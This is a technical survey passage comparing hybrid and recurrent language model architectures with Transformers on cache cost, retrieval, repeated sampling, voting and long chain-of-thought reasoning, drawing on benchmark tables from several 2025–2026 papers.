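Replacing 24 of the 32 attention layers in a Transformer with Llama-3-8B's dimensions with recurrent layers would cut both the KV cache and the attention work by 75%. The cache would still gain an entry per token in each of the other eight layers, and the attention work would still quadruple whenever the reasoning chain doubled in length.

The total saving is smaller because the rest of the network does the same work for every token. The table uses Brown and colleagues' formula for arithmetic operations and assumes that a recurrent layer adds no work beyond its share of the parameters.

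| Attention layers | Cache, 32K-token chain | Cache, 1M-token chain | Total arithmetic, 32K-token chain | Total arithmetic, 1M-token chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 32 | 4 GiB | 128 GiB | 100% | 100% |
| 8 of 32 | 1 GiB | 32 GiB | 74% | 29% |
| 4 of 32 | 512 MiB | 16 GiB | 69% | 17% |
| 1 of 32 | 128 MiB | 4 GiB | 66% | 8% |

At 32K tokens, cutting attention from four layers to one saves memory but almost no arithmetic. The memory savings matter when a server runs many reasoning chains at once.

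The share of attention layers also limits how much arithmetic a hybrid can save. If one layer in four uses attention, the hybrid does at least a quarter of the Transformer's arithmetic on a chain of the same length, however long the chain is. A purely recurrent model has no such minimum. If the hybrid needs five times as many tokens or samples to reach the same accuracy, it does more arithmetic in total than the Transformer at any length.

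### Both mixers in one layer

Falcon-H1, a 2025 model family from the Technology Innovation Institute, runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side in every layer and combines their outputs. *Speed Always Wins* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this an intra-layer hybrid and the stacked design an inter-layer hybrid.

In a parallel design, the cache size depends on the number of attention heads in each layer. If a quarter of the heads use full attention, the cache is about a quarter the size of a Transformer's, as in a stacked hybrid with one attention layer in four. But every layer in the parallel design can retrieve information from earlier tokens, so a model that needs several successive lookups can in principle do one per layer instead of one every few layers. The drawback is that each layer has to run both attention and a recurrent mixer.

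Designers can also choose which individual attention heads to keep. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a hybrid made from the Transformer Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers removed the Transformer's attention heads one at a time and measured how far accuracy fell on a key-value lookup task. The most important heads were concentrated in a few layers, particularly layers 8 to 10 of 16. The researchers kept the top 20 heads and converted the other 492 into state-space heads. When they removed heads from the hybrid, 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical to retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 state-space heads.

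Only 4% of the heads in that hybrid use attention, compared with a quarter in many stacked models. But those heads were selected using one lookup task, and a long mathematical argument may require other heads that the task doesn't use.

### How much attention, and how robust is it?

In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026), Liu, He and Qiu's OpenMOSS team trained models of 376 and 776 million parameters in which each layer mixed full-attention heads with another type. These other heads used rotary attention, sliding-window attention or a gated form of linear attention, including Gated DeltaNet. The full-attention heads, which had no position encoding, made up a quarter, half or three quarters of the total.

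Using full attention in a quarter of the layers worked best in most cases, on texts both within and beyond the training length. A higher share hurt performance on texts longer than the training length. Hybrids with linear attention were less sensitive to the ratio than those with rotary attention, so for these hybrids one in four is more a reasonable default than a sharp optimum.

To see why more full attention didn't help, Liu and colleagues added random noise to one type of head at a time in models with equal numbers of both. The noise hurt long-context scores more in the windowed or linear heads than in the full-attention heads. In the mixtures with rotary attention, the full-attention heads more often gave a high weight to the item that the model had to retrieve, but they also spread their weight over many irrelevant tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that a few full-attention heads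 roughly locate the item and the other heads filter out the noise.

The roles of attention and recurrent heads are therefore less separate than Michalak and Abreu's experiment suggests. Removing attention destroys retrieval, but the recurrent heads seem to help the model use the retrieved information. The noise tests used small models and texts of only 4K tokens, and adding noise to a head is a milder intervention than removing it.

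Because so few layers do the lookups, changing them can greatly reduce a hybrid's recall. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) describes this loss after fine-tuning on chains of thought, the usual way to produce a reasoning model, and proposes restoring the weights of selected attention layers. In pure Transformers, the method disables each layer's queries and keys in turn and selects the quarter of layers whose disabling causes the largest average drop on three retrieval tests.

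NVIDIA had a similar problem with Nemotron 3.5 Super. After training on 65.4 billion tokens of software-engineering data, with contexts of up to 256K tokens, the model scored only 33.5 on RULER at a million tokens. Another 9 billion tokens of long-context training raised the score to 81.0. This fix took relatively little training, but the developers had to test for the problem to know they needed it. NVIDIA doesn't trace the problem to particular layers, so the attention layers are only a likely cause.

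### Switching mixers along the text

Stacked and parallel hybrids use the same mix of attention and recurrence for every token. *Multi-Mixer Models* (Li, Trockman et al., 2026) presents Oryx, a Google Research design that can instead process one stretch of text with attention and the next with a recurrent update.

Every Oryx layer computes one key and one value for each token, then writes them to both a KV cache and a recurrent state. Attention reads the cache, and Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet reads the state. Both memories cover the whole text whichever one is being read, so the model can switch between attention and recurrent modes at any token. The two modes share more than 90% of the weights but use separate queries. In tests at 350 million parameters, sharing the queries as well made both modes slightly worse at predicting text.

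Li and colleagues trained the model by splitting each text into 128-token chunks and randomly assigning each chunk to recurrent or attention mode in a 3:1 ratio. Models trained with one mode per text predicted equally well on average, but some failed badly when they switched from Mamba-2 to attention.

The table shows the average accuracy of the largest models (1.4 billion parameters) on six tests of extracting facts from text and three tests of finding a hidden item, all with 2K-token contexts. The Oryx models read the context in one mode, then switched to the other for the question and answer.

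| Model | Reads the context with | Answers with | Fact extraction | Hidden item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | attention | attention | 42.6% | 94.8% |
| Mamba-2 | Mamba-2 | Mamba-2 | 30.4% | 46.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | 32.8% | 57.2% |
| Oryx (Mamba-2) | Mamba-2 | attention | 43.9% | 85.1% |
| Oryx (Mamba-2) | attention | Mamba-2 | 30.5% | 36.7% |
| Oryx (Gated DeltaNet) | Gated DeltaNet | attention | 41.4% | 97.5% |
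| Oryx (Gated DeltaNet) | attention | Gated DeltaNet | 32.3% | 87.1% |

On fact extraction, accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the model generates the answer with attention or recurrence. If it uses attention, processing the context with recurrence lowers accuracy only slightly, because the keys and values are cached anyway. Processing the context with attention doesn't help a recurrent layer generate the answer, because that layer can still use only its state.

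Li and colleagues suggest that a model could write most of its reasoning in recurrent mode and use attention to check it or to write the answer. Using attention only for the last 1,000 tokens of a 32,768-token chain would take about 6% of the cache reads of full attention. It wouldn't save any memory, since the model has to keep the whole cache as well as the recurrent state. In recurrent mode, the model could recall earlier tokens only through that state, so it would have to switch to attention when a step needed an exact earlier result. Li and colleagues assigned the modes by hand and didn't test long reasoning chains.

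### Making the remaining attention subquadratic

A hybrid is strictly subquadratic only if its attention layers also don't attend to the whole text, for example because they use a sliding window. Fichtl and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's Griffin, which combines a linear recurrence with windowed attention, and Samba, which alternates Mamba layers with windowed attention layers. Both do constant work per token and use fixed memory. Griffin models of 7 and 14 billion parameters were competitive with Llama-2 after much less training. But the copying limit for fixed-size memories still applies to both designs.

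Sparse attention avoids that limit because it keeps the stored tokens. *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026) describes a model converted from a pretrained Transformer, with 25% sparse-attention layers and 75% linear-attention layers. It runs with a million tokens on a single consumer graphics card, where the Transformer Qwen3-8B runs out of memory. On short tasks, its general abilities are comparable to Qwen3-8B's.

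Linear attention can also cover the text that sparse attention skips. *SPLA* (2026) divides the text into blocks and applies exact attention to a few of them. It also runs linear attention over the whole text, subtracts the contribution of the selected blocks so that they don't count twice, and adds the rest to the exact result. If the selection misses a relevant block, the layer still has an approximate version of it. *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) similarly uses linear attention for tokens that sparse attention would ignore.

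Liu and colleagues tested windowed attention in stacked hybrids with one full-attention layer for every three layers that need less computation. After training on 4K-token texts, hybrids with a 128-token window handled longer texts better than hybrids with linear attention. After further training on 32K-token texts, the linear-attention hybrids did better. Much of the extra training had gone into the windowed layers, which still couldn't attend beyond 128 tokens. Widening the window to 2,048 tokens and giving more weight to tokens that depend on distant text made the windowed hybrids competitive with those using Gated DeltaNet.

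Liu and colleagues then limited the linear attention itself to a window of recent tokens, to keep the layer's decay factors from multiplying over longer distances than they did in training. They start a new recurrent state every 1,024 tokens and take each output from a state that covers the last 3,000 to 4,000 tokens. A model generating text this way would have to keep four overlapping states.

They also multiplied the attention scores in the full-attention layers by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, because attention weights spread more thinly as the text gets longer. For a model trained on 4K tokens, the factor at 64K is 4/3.

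The table shows how a 776-million-parameter Gated DeltaNet hybrid performed at 64K tokens, sixteen times its training length, without further training.

| Version | Number hidden in repetitive filler | Number hidden in essays | UUID hidden in essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Scaled attention scores only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Windowed linear attention only | 99% | 53% | 31% |
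| Both | 100% | 90% | 53% |

Scaling the attention scores helped on the harder tests only when the linear layers also had a window. The UUID result is better than it looks, because the unchanged model scored only 62% at its training length of 4K. These gains apply to texts longer than those in training, so a developer who can train on long texts may not need the window.

The hybrid's computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text, because one layer in four attends to all of it. Only those layers can reach more than about 4,000 tokens back. Limiting them to a window as well would make the computation linear, but the model would lose access to the start of a long reasoning chain. Sparse attention could reduce the computation while keeping that access, but Liu and colleagues haven't yet tested it in these hybrids, nor have they tested their models on complex reasoning.

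## Does repeated sampling help recurrent models as much?

In early 2025, two groups tested whether recurrent and hybrid models can make up for slightly worse samples by drawing more of them in the same time. Paliotta and colleagues found that Mamba models had better coverage than their Transformer teachers for most time budgets. Chaudhry, Kulkarni and Pehlevan (2025), in *Test-time scaling meets associative memory*, found that recurrent and hybrid models gain consistently less than Transformers from extra computation. These findings conflict less than they appear to, since a model can gain less from each extra sample and still perform better overall if its samples take a quarter of the time.

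### Distilled Mamba models against the clock

Few recurrent models were good at mathematics when Paliotta and colleagues began, so a direct comparison would mostly have measured how much mathematical training each model had. Merrill and colleagues list the 7-billion-parameter Falcon Mamba at 18.2% on MATH and the Transformer Olmo 3 at 40.1%, even with equal amounts of training text. Paliotta and colleagues instead used distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. The teachers were Meta's Llama 3.2 Transformers with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and each student trained on only 8 billion tokens.

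The pure Mamba students have no attention layers, while the hybrid students keep 4 attention layers of 16 at the smaller size and 6 of 26 at the larger. To build a hybrid, Paliotta and colleagues copied the query, key, value and output matrices of each replaced attention layer into the new Mamba layer and left the rest of the network unchanged. They then trained the whole student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities by minimizing the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalizes a student for giving probability to a token that is very unlikely under the teacher. A student trained this way imitates the teacher's most likely continuations better than its full range, which could make the student's samples less varied.

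The speed test ran on one H100 chip. Each model generated 512 tokens from a 512-token prompt, and the timing excluded reading the prompt. The students were up to 3.7 times as fast as the 1B teacher and up to 4.2 times as fast as the 3B teacher, and their advantage grew with the number of answers generated at once. The 3B teacher ran out of memory at 512 simultaneous answers, so it generated them in two batches of 256, which took 58.8 seconds. The 3B hybrid generated all 512 answers in 11.6 seconds, 5.1 times as fast (about 22,600 tokens per second against 4,500).

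For the accuracy tests, Paliotta and colleagues let the models write up to 2,048 tokens per answer on 500 problems from MATH and 500 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The students had slightly lower coverage than their teachers for a given number of samples, but they reached the same coverage in roughly half the time. If a student runs four times as fast and needs half the time, it has to draw about twice as many samples, so its weaker answers cancel about half of its speed advantage.

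The students did less well when a vote or a reward model had to choose the final answer. They were more accurate than a teacher of the same size at short time budgets, but less accurate at long ones. Paliotta and colleagues point out that a larger student can make up part of this difference. The 3B hybrid was faster and more accurate than the 1B Transformer, so someone with a little more time could switch to a larger hybrid instead of a small Transformer. At the largest budgets, though, the 3B Transformer remained the best choice. Paliotta and colleagues conjecture that a still larger student would beat it, but a Transformer of that student's size would presumably overtake it in turn at long budgets.

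Several details of the setup affect how far these results carry:

- The speed test used outputs of 512 tokens, while reasoning models write thousands. Longer outputs would increase the speed advantage but also require more recall from a fixed-size state, and answers of at most 2,048 tokens hardly test that.
- The Transformers ran on good attention code but without the memory management of a modern serving system. By the usual formula, 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens need 56 GiB of cache in Llama 3.2 3B, and the weights take about 6 GB. That should fit in the chip's 80 GB, so the out-of-memory error probably owes something to the software.
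- The time budget counts only the generation of samples. Weighted best-of-N also needs an 8-billion-parameter Transformer to score every sample, and a student that draws five times as many samples needs five times as much scoring.
- The students are specialists. When a general chat dataset replaced the mathematical one in the last stage of training, the smaller pure Mamba student lost more than 10 points on MATH, although it gained more than 5 on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

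Paliotta and colleagues ruled out one unfair advantage by training the Llama teachers further on the same mathematical data, which barely changed the teachers' coverage or accuracy. After a further 8 billion tokens of fine-tuning, the hybrids surpassed the original Llama models in coverage and in voting accuracy for a given number of samples. Because this extra training closed the gap, the gap more likely came from a flaw in the distillation than from a limit of the architecture.

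### Smaller gains, and what attention changes

Chaudhry, Kulkarni and Pehlevan agree that extra computation helps models like Mamba, but claim that it helps them less than it helps Transformers. They also found that this shortfall goes together with weaker associative recall.

Kulkarni extended this work in a master's thesis in August 2025, partly because when a distilled student does worse than its teacher, either the architecture or the distillation could be the cause. Kulkarni therefore trained small models from scratch on the same mix of mathematical questions and answers. Each model had 12 layers and about 150 million parameters, and training on 37.1 billion tokens took about 30 hours on two H100 chips. The hybrids had six, three or two attention layers, spread evenly through the network, and one version had none. The remaining layers were either Mamba or Gated DeltaNet.

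On GSM8K, with a majority vote over the samples, the Mamba models' accuracy rose with the number of attention layers, while the Gated DeltaNet models' accuracy peaked at two or three attention layers out of twelve. Kulkarni concludes that such hybrids can reason about as well as a pure Transformer. With two attention layers, making one of them the last layer of the network improved results greatly.

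This difference fits how the two kinds of layer update their state. Gated DeltaNet corrects the value stored for a key, while Mamba only fades old content and adds new content, so Gated DeltaNet should need less help from attention to keep track of intermediate results. But the Mamba models were also harder to train, which could explain part of the difference. Their training loss was prone to sudden spikes, which became rarer when Kulkarni chose a more cautious setting for the part of the layer that controls how much it writes. Kulkarni tried several settings for each model and kept the one that predicted text best, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, examine how scaling and optimization affect recurrent models' recall, and note that recall correlates well with language modeling in general.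 The correlation that Chaudhry and colleagues found could therefore partly reflect overall quality, because a model that is worse at most things tends to recall less and gain less from sampling.

Kulkarni also distilled Llama 3.2 1B into hybrids with between a quarter and all of the attention layers replaced. As before, Mamba hybrids got better with more attention, while Gated DeltaNet hybrids did best with only a few attention layers. Even the version with only Gated DeltaNet did fairly well, with high coverage on MATH. None of the distilled models fully matched the teacher, so Kulkarni says it is hard to separate the limits of the architecture from flaws in the distillation.

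This study and the one by Paliotta and colleagues both train models on OpenMathInstruct-2, a collection of problems and solutions that Llama 3.1 405B generated from the GSM8K and MATH datasets, and test them on other problems from the same two datasets. Both therefore measure how well a model samples answers to familiar kinds of problems that need only short solutions, and neither shows how recurrent models do on unfamiliar kinds.

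### Tracing a graph

To see why attention helps, Kulkarni looked inside the distilled Mamba hybrids using a non-mathematical task. A program places common nouns such as "apple", "bird" and "car" on a grid without regard to their meanings. The model then reads a long random walk on the grid, in which each word is a neighbor of the one before. The model is not told about the grid and can infer it only from which words keep appearing next to each other.

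Kulkarni averaged each word's last-layer vectors over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. If the model represents the grid's layout, words that are neighbors on the grid should lie close together in the plot. Earlier research had found that this layout appears quite suddenly in Transformers once the walk is long enough. The hybrids with many attention layers also formed the grid, but it became less clear as Mamba layers replaced attention. Kulkarni hypothesizes that attention is the main way a model builds new relations from its context, because it can compare every token with every other.

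The evidence consists of plots, with no quantitative score. A blurred plot could mean that the model lacks the layout or represents it in directions the plot leaves out. The distilled models also had other weaknesses. But if something similar happens with mathematical problems, a model that doesn't capture how the quantities in a problem relate will probably fail in most of its samples, and drawing more won't help much.

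### When more samples make up for worse ones

Suppose a Transformer solves a problem with probability 0.20 per sample, and a recurrent model solves it with probability 0.15. With eight samples, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.80⁸, or 83%, for the Transformer and 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73%, for the recurrent model. If the recurrent model is four times as fast, it can draw 32 samples in the same time, and its chance rises to 1 − 0.85³², or more than 99%. It needs only 11 samples to match the Transformer's eight, so being 1.4 times as fast would be enough.

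The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and that the recurrent model can solve every problem. Independence is safe enough, since each sample is a separate random draw from the same model. The assumption about solvability is much more doubtful. A recurrent model that averages 15% with one sample could instead have a 20% chance on three quarters of the problems and no chance on the rest. These are the results for both versions:

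| Samples | Transformer, 20% on every problem | Recurrent model, 15% on every problem | Recurrent model, 20% on three quarters and 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| 8 | 83% | 73% | 62% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 74.9% |
| 128 | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The two recurrent models score the same on an ordinary test with one sample per problem. But the model in the last column can't match the Transformer's eight-sample score, however many samples its speed allows. A real language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability, but this changes little. If the model's chance of solving each problem in the hard quarter is 0.1% instead of zero, it needs about 700 samples per problem to solve half of them.

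A fixed-size state could produce this pattern. Suppose each solution must look up earlier results several times, and one wrong lookup makes it fail. Suppose also that attention succeeds in 99.9% of lookups and a recurrent layer in 99% (both figures are invented).

| Lookups needed | Attention: chance per sample | Recurrent: chance per sample | Samples for 90% coverage, attention | Samples for 90% coverage, recurrent |
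|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 82% | 13% | 2 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | 6 | about 53,000 |

The handicap is negligible on short problems, but on long ones no realistic speed advantage can make up for it. Real models can notice and repair some errors, so the drop should be less steep. Still, this mechanism could plausibly explain the link Chaudhry and colleagues found between recall and sampling gains. It also suggests that GSM8K and MATH are close to the best case for recurrent models, because their solutions are short.

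Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems. For Transformers, Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of coverage falls roughly as a·k⁻ᵇ with the number of samples k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves that b is smaller when more problems have success rates near zero. A student with the same b as its teacher needs a constant multiple of the teacher's samples to match its coverage, but if the student's b is smaller, that multiple grows as the teacher takes more samples.

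For example, if a = 1 for both models and b is 0.5 for the Transformer and 0.4 for the recurrent model, the recurrent model needs k^1.25 samples to match k Transformer samples. This is about 3 times as many at k = 100 and 10 times as many at k = 10,000. A speed advantage of 5.1 times, the best that Paliotta and colleagues measured, would be cancelled out at about 680 Transformer samples, when coverage is 96%. The recurrent model would do better at most budgets anyone is likely to use, but worse at the largest.

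Fitting a curve to the spread of success rates across problems can show which case applies without drawing thousands of samples. The fit estimates b with 2 to 4 orders of magnitude less computation than the standard method. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar fit to predict coverage at large k. Comparing this spread for a student and its teacher would test, with little compute, whether the student can no longer solve some problems at all. The results of Paliotta and colleagues are encouraging, because they saw only a small gap in coverage at high k, and a large gap should remain if distillation had made many problems unsolvable.

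### Why voting is less forgiving

As the number of samples grows, a majority vote converges on the model's most common answer. Suppose the Transformer gives the correct answer to a problem 20% of the time and its most common wrong answer 18% of the time. With 1,000 samples, the correct answer gets more votes in about 85% of cases, and more samples bring this closer to 100%. If the faster recurrent model gives the correct answer 15% of the time and that wrong answer 20% of the time, extra samples lower its accuracy on this problem, from 15% with one sample to less than 1% with a vote over 1,000.

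This probably explains why Paliotta and colleagues' student models kept their lead in coverage for longer than their lead in accuracy. They also found a much larger gap between the 1B and 3B models in voting than in coverage, and the small models were often the most efficient choice for coverage. Both small and distilled models can often find a correct answer without making it their most common one.

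The gain from voting also depends on training, which makes architectures hard to compare. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares answers with and without reasoning from the same weights. On 500 MATH problems, the model gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without it. Voting helps less when a model's errors agree, and going from one sample to eight appeared to help three times as much without reasoning as with it. A difference in voting gains between a Mamba model and a Transformer with different reasoning training is therefore weak evidence about Mamba.

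### Hybrids trained to reason

The student models in Paliotta and colleagues' study wrote short solutions. *M1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which shares three researchers with that study, presents a hybrid model that writes long chains of thought. M1 (Mamba) has 3 billion parameters and keeps attention in 6 of its 28 layers. The team distilled it from Llama 3.2 3B, then trained it on solutions from reasoning models and finally with reinforcement learning. They compared it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Transformer half its size.

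On 500 MATH problems, M1 (Mamba), a hybrid model, scored 81.7% with one sample and 89.5% with a majority vote over 32. The Transformer went from 83.9% to 91.0%. Voting removed about the same share of each model's errors, 43% for M1 and 44% for the Transformer, which suggests that the hybrid gains as much from voting as the Transformer does. On AIME 2024, voting raised M1's score from 23% to 45%, but the test has only 30 problems, so each one counts for more than three points.

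Using vLLM, a program for serving language models, the hybrid generated 15,169 tokens per second and the Transformer 7,263. At those speeds, 32 samples of 8K tokens take about 17 seconds for the hybrid and 36 for the Transformer. Their accuracy on AIME was nearly equal at larger numbers of samples, so the hybrid was more accurate for a given generation time. The models differ in more than architecture, however. The Transformer is smaller, which makes it faster than a 3B Transformer would be. It also came from a model trained on more than a trillion mathematical tokens, while M1 (Mamba) used fewer than 50 billion tokens in all of its additional training.

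Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon-H1R*, tested sampling on a larger scale with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model built on the parallel hybrid Falcon-H1. Their method, DeepConf, generates 16 chains of thought to set a confidence threshold, then starts 496 more, stopping any chain whose recent confidence falls below it. The final answer comes from a vote. The table compares each model's ordinary score with its score after 512 chains. All the other models in the table are Transformers.

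| Model | AIME 2024, ordinary → 512 chains | AIME 2025, ordinary → 512 chains | GPQA-Diamond, ordinary → 512 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B (hybrid) | 88.1 → 96.7 | 83.1 → 96.7 | 61.3 → 70.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.9 → 80.0 | 65.8 → 80.0 | 61.2 → 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 83.3 → 90.0 | 75.8 → 82.8 | 61.4 → 59.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 77.2 → 86.7 | 71.2 → 83.3 | 67.9 → 73.2 |
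| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 → 86.7 | 71.0 → 86.7 | 67.3 → 70.1 |

The hybrid gained 8.6, 13.6 and 8.9 points. Its gains on the two AIME exams were near the top of the Transformers' range, even though it started higher and had less room to improve. On GPQA-Diamond, it gained more than any of the Transformers. It also wrote much less, with chains totaling 95.1 million tokens on AIME 2025, compared with 145.9 to 177.2 million for the Transformers.

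These numbers suggest that hybrids don't always gain less from sampling. But the models differ in training data, size and the length of chain they could write, so we can't conclude from the table that the architecture caused the gains. Another hybrid, Nemotron-H-8B, reached only 43.3% on AIME 2025 with the same 512-chain procedure. Falcon-H1R also has attention in every layer, so we can't generalize from its results to purely recurrent models. The smaller gains that Chaudhry and colleagues reported may therefore still hold for models with little or no attention, which offer the largest speedups.

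A hybrid can also use extra samples for more than voting. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's large hybrid, that writes proofs in ordinary language, checks them and refines them. It scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, without a formal proof checker, outside tools or internet access. Its developers' main practical lesson was that, besides generating more proofs, the system needed to refine them using its own checks and run a separate, computationally expensive stage to choose which proof to submit.

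## Does a longer chain of thought help them as much?

Lengthening a chain of thought requires a recurrent layer to remember information for longer, whereas drawing more samples does not, because each sample starts again from the same short prompt. At token 30,000, the state has to hold the question, the results still needed and some record of failed attempts in the same number of bits as at token 300. Recurrent layers also save the most computation on long chains.

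### M1 (Mamba) beside a smaller Transformer

Few developers have plotted accuracy against chain length for both a hybrid and a Transformer. Wang and colleagues did so for their small hybrid, M1 (Mamba), and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Transformer half its size. They measured accuracy on AIME 2025 with a single chain limited to each of five lengths. Accuracy rose with the limit for both models. When they plotted accuracy against generation time, the hybrid was ahead at four of the five lengths.

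They calculated these times by dividing each length by the model's best throughput, which gives the hybrid roughly half the time at every length. In direct speed tests with 128 chains at once, the hybrid was always at least twice as fast as the same-size Llama 3.2 3B, and 2.64 times as fast for the longest chains. The calculation therefore probably underestimates the hybrid's advantage on long chains.

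With one sample of up to 32K tokens, M1 (Mamba) and the Transformer had similar scores on AIME 2025 (22.0% and 23.5%) and OlympiadBench (43.6% and 43.3%). The Transformer scored higher on AIME 2024 (28.9% to 23.0%) and AMC 2023 (62.9% to 56.0%).

Most of the hybrid's ability came from training on long chains:

| After this training stage | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from Llama 3.2 3B | 38% | 0% |
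| Fine-tuning on ordinary worked solutions | 45% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on 8 billion tokens from reasoning models | 74% | 17% |
| Reinforcement learning, 50 steps | 82% | 23% |

The third stage used examples of up to 24,576 tokens. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model tried each problem eight times and received a reward for correct answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens in that stage, it scored below 7.5% on AIME 2025, and with 24K it scored 22.5%. These runs cover only M1 (Mamba), so they don't show whether a Transformer would have gained as much from the higher limit.

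Wang and colleagues also tried a shorter training process, distilling directly from the small DeepSeek-R1 model and then fine-tuning on the reasoning data alone. The resulting model scored 38% on MATH-500 and 3.3% on AIME 2024. They suspect that 8 billion tokens were too few to transfer reasoning into Mamba layers. A weak score on long chains can therefore come from the conversion, even when the architecture is capable of more.

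### Reasoning without any attention

M1 (Mamba) can still attend to its whole chain of thought through its six attention layers. *Scaling Reasoning without Attention* (Zhao, Wu and Kong, 2025) introduces PromptCoT-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model with no attention layers. It has only Mamba-2 layers, so all its information about its chain is in the state.

They started from Mamba Codestral, a code model from Mistral, and trained it in two phases. The first used 1.88 million problems in programming, mathematics and related subjects, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, two strong reasoning models. The second used about 734,000 harder examples, of which 256,000 came from PromptCoT. This method generates difficult problems by giving a model a few concepts and having it write out how an expert would combine them, then write a problem that fits. The longest training examples had 16,384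 tokens in the first phase and 20,480 in the second.

The table shows single-sample accuracy. The last row comes from the results that Wang and colleagues list, and the rest from Zhao and colleagues.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptCoT-Mamba, 7B | 35.2 | 24.6 | 84.6 | 50.7 | 29.9 |
| PromptCoT-Mamba, mathematics version | 42.9 | 30.8 | 88.0 | 52.1 | 20.3 |
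| S1.1, 7B (Transformer) | 19.2 | 17.5 | 82.0 | 43.1 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27B (Transformer) | 32.6 | 24.0 | 89.0 | 54.2 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8B (Transformer) | 50.4 | 32.9 | 89.8 | 54.2 | – |

The attention-free PromptCoT-Mamba beat Google's Gemma 3 27B by 2.6 points on AIME 2024, 0.6 on AIME 2025 and 3.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. Gemma is almost four times as large, but it is a general instruction-following model that wasn't trained on reasoning chains the way PromptCoT-Mamba was. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and with 16 samples each, the 0.6-point lead is about three correct answers out of 480. Gemma was ahead by 3 to 4.4 points on the other four benchmarks.

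S1.1 and two other Transformers in the comparison match PromptCoT-Mamba in size, but they started from different models and learned from different data. None of the comparisons is matched in training. Zhao and colleagues left out a stronger competitor, the 8B Transformer in the last row, which also learned from DeepSeek-R1. It scored higher than even the mathematics version of PromptCoT-Mamba on all four mathematics tests, although the two groups' test settings may differ.

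Changing the training data changed PromptCoT-Mamba's scores by much more than its margin over Gemma. Without the second training phase, it scored 11.7% on AIME 2024 instead of 35.2%. That phase also included ordinary problems and longer examples, so the invented problems may account for only part of the gain. When the model was trained on only one of the two first-phase datasets, again without the second phase, it scored 19.2%, better than with both.

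So a model with no attention can write chains good enough to solve about a third of AIME 2024. How much it gains from longer chains is unknown, because Zhao and colleagues tested it with a single limit of 65,536 tokens. That limit is more than three times the length of its longest training example, and Mamba often does badly on texts longer than those it was trained on. Lu and Huang (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, attribute this to the matrix that controls how the state decays. On longer inputs the state behaves in ways not seen in training, and rescaling the matrix after training helps considerably.

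### From 40,000 tokens to 80,000

MiniMax's report *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a much larger hybrid, unrelated to M1 (Mamba), with 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active for any token. One layer in eight uses full attention, and the others use lightning attention, a fast form of linear attention. MiniMax released one version that can think for up to 40,000 tokens and another for up to 80,000, which allows a before-and-after comparison with longer chains of thought.

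| Benchmark | What it tests | 40K | 80K | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 83.3 | 86.0 | +2.7 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 74.6 | 76.9 | +2.3 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 96.0 | 96.8 | +0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 62.3 | 65.0 | +2.7 |
| FullStackBench | programming | 67.6 | 68.3 | +0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software issues | 55.6 | 56.0 | +0.4 |
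| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 69.2 | 70.0 | +0.8 |
| HLE, without tools | very hard expert questions | 7.2 | 8.4 | +1.2 |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | 80.1 | 86.8 | +6.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge | 80.6 | 81.1 | +0.5 |
| OpenAI-MRCR, 128K | finding one of several similar items | 76.1 | 73.4 | −2.7 |
| OpenAI-MRCR, 1M | the same in a longer text | 58.6 | 56.2 | −2.4 |
| LongBench-v2 | questions about long documents | 61.0 | 61.5 | +0.5 |
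| TAU-bench, airline | customer service with tools | 60.0 | 62.0 | +2.0 |
| TAU-bench, retail | customer service with tools | 67.8 | 63.5 | −4.3 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 17.9 | 18.5 | +0.6 |
| MultiChallenge | long conversations | 44.7 | 44.7 | 0 |

The larger budget raised scores on 13 of the 17 tests, usually by less than three points. The only big gain was on logic puzzles. Scores fell on both tests of finding an item among similar ones and on one of the customer-service tests.

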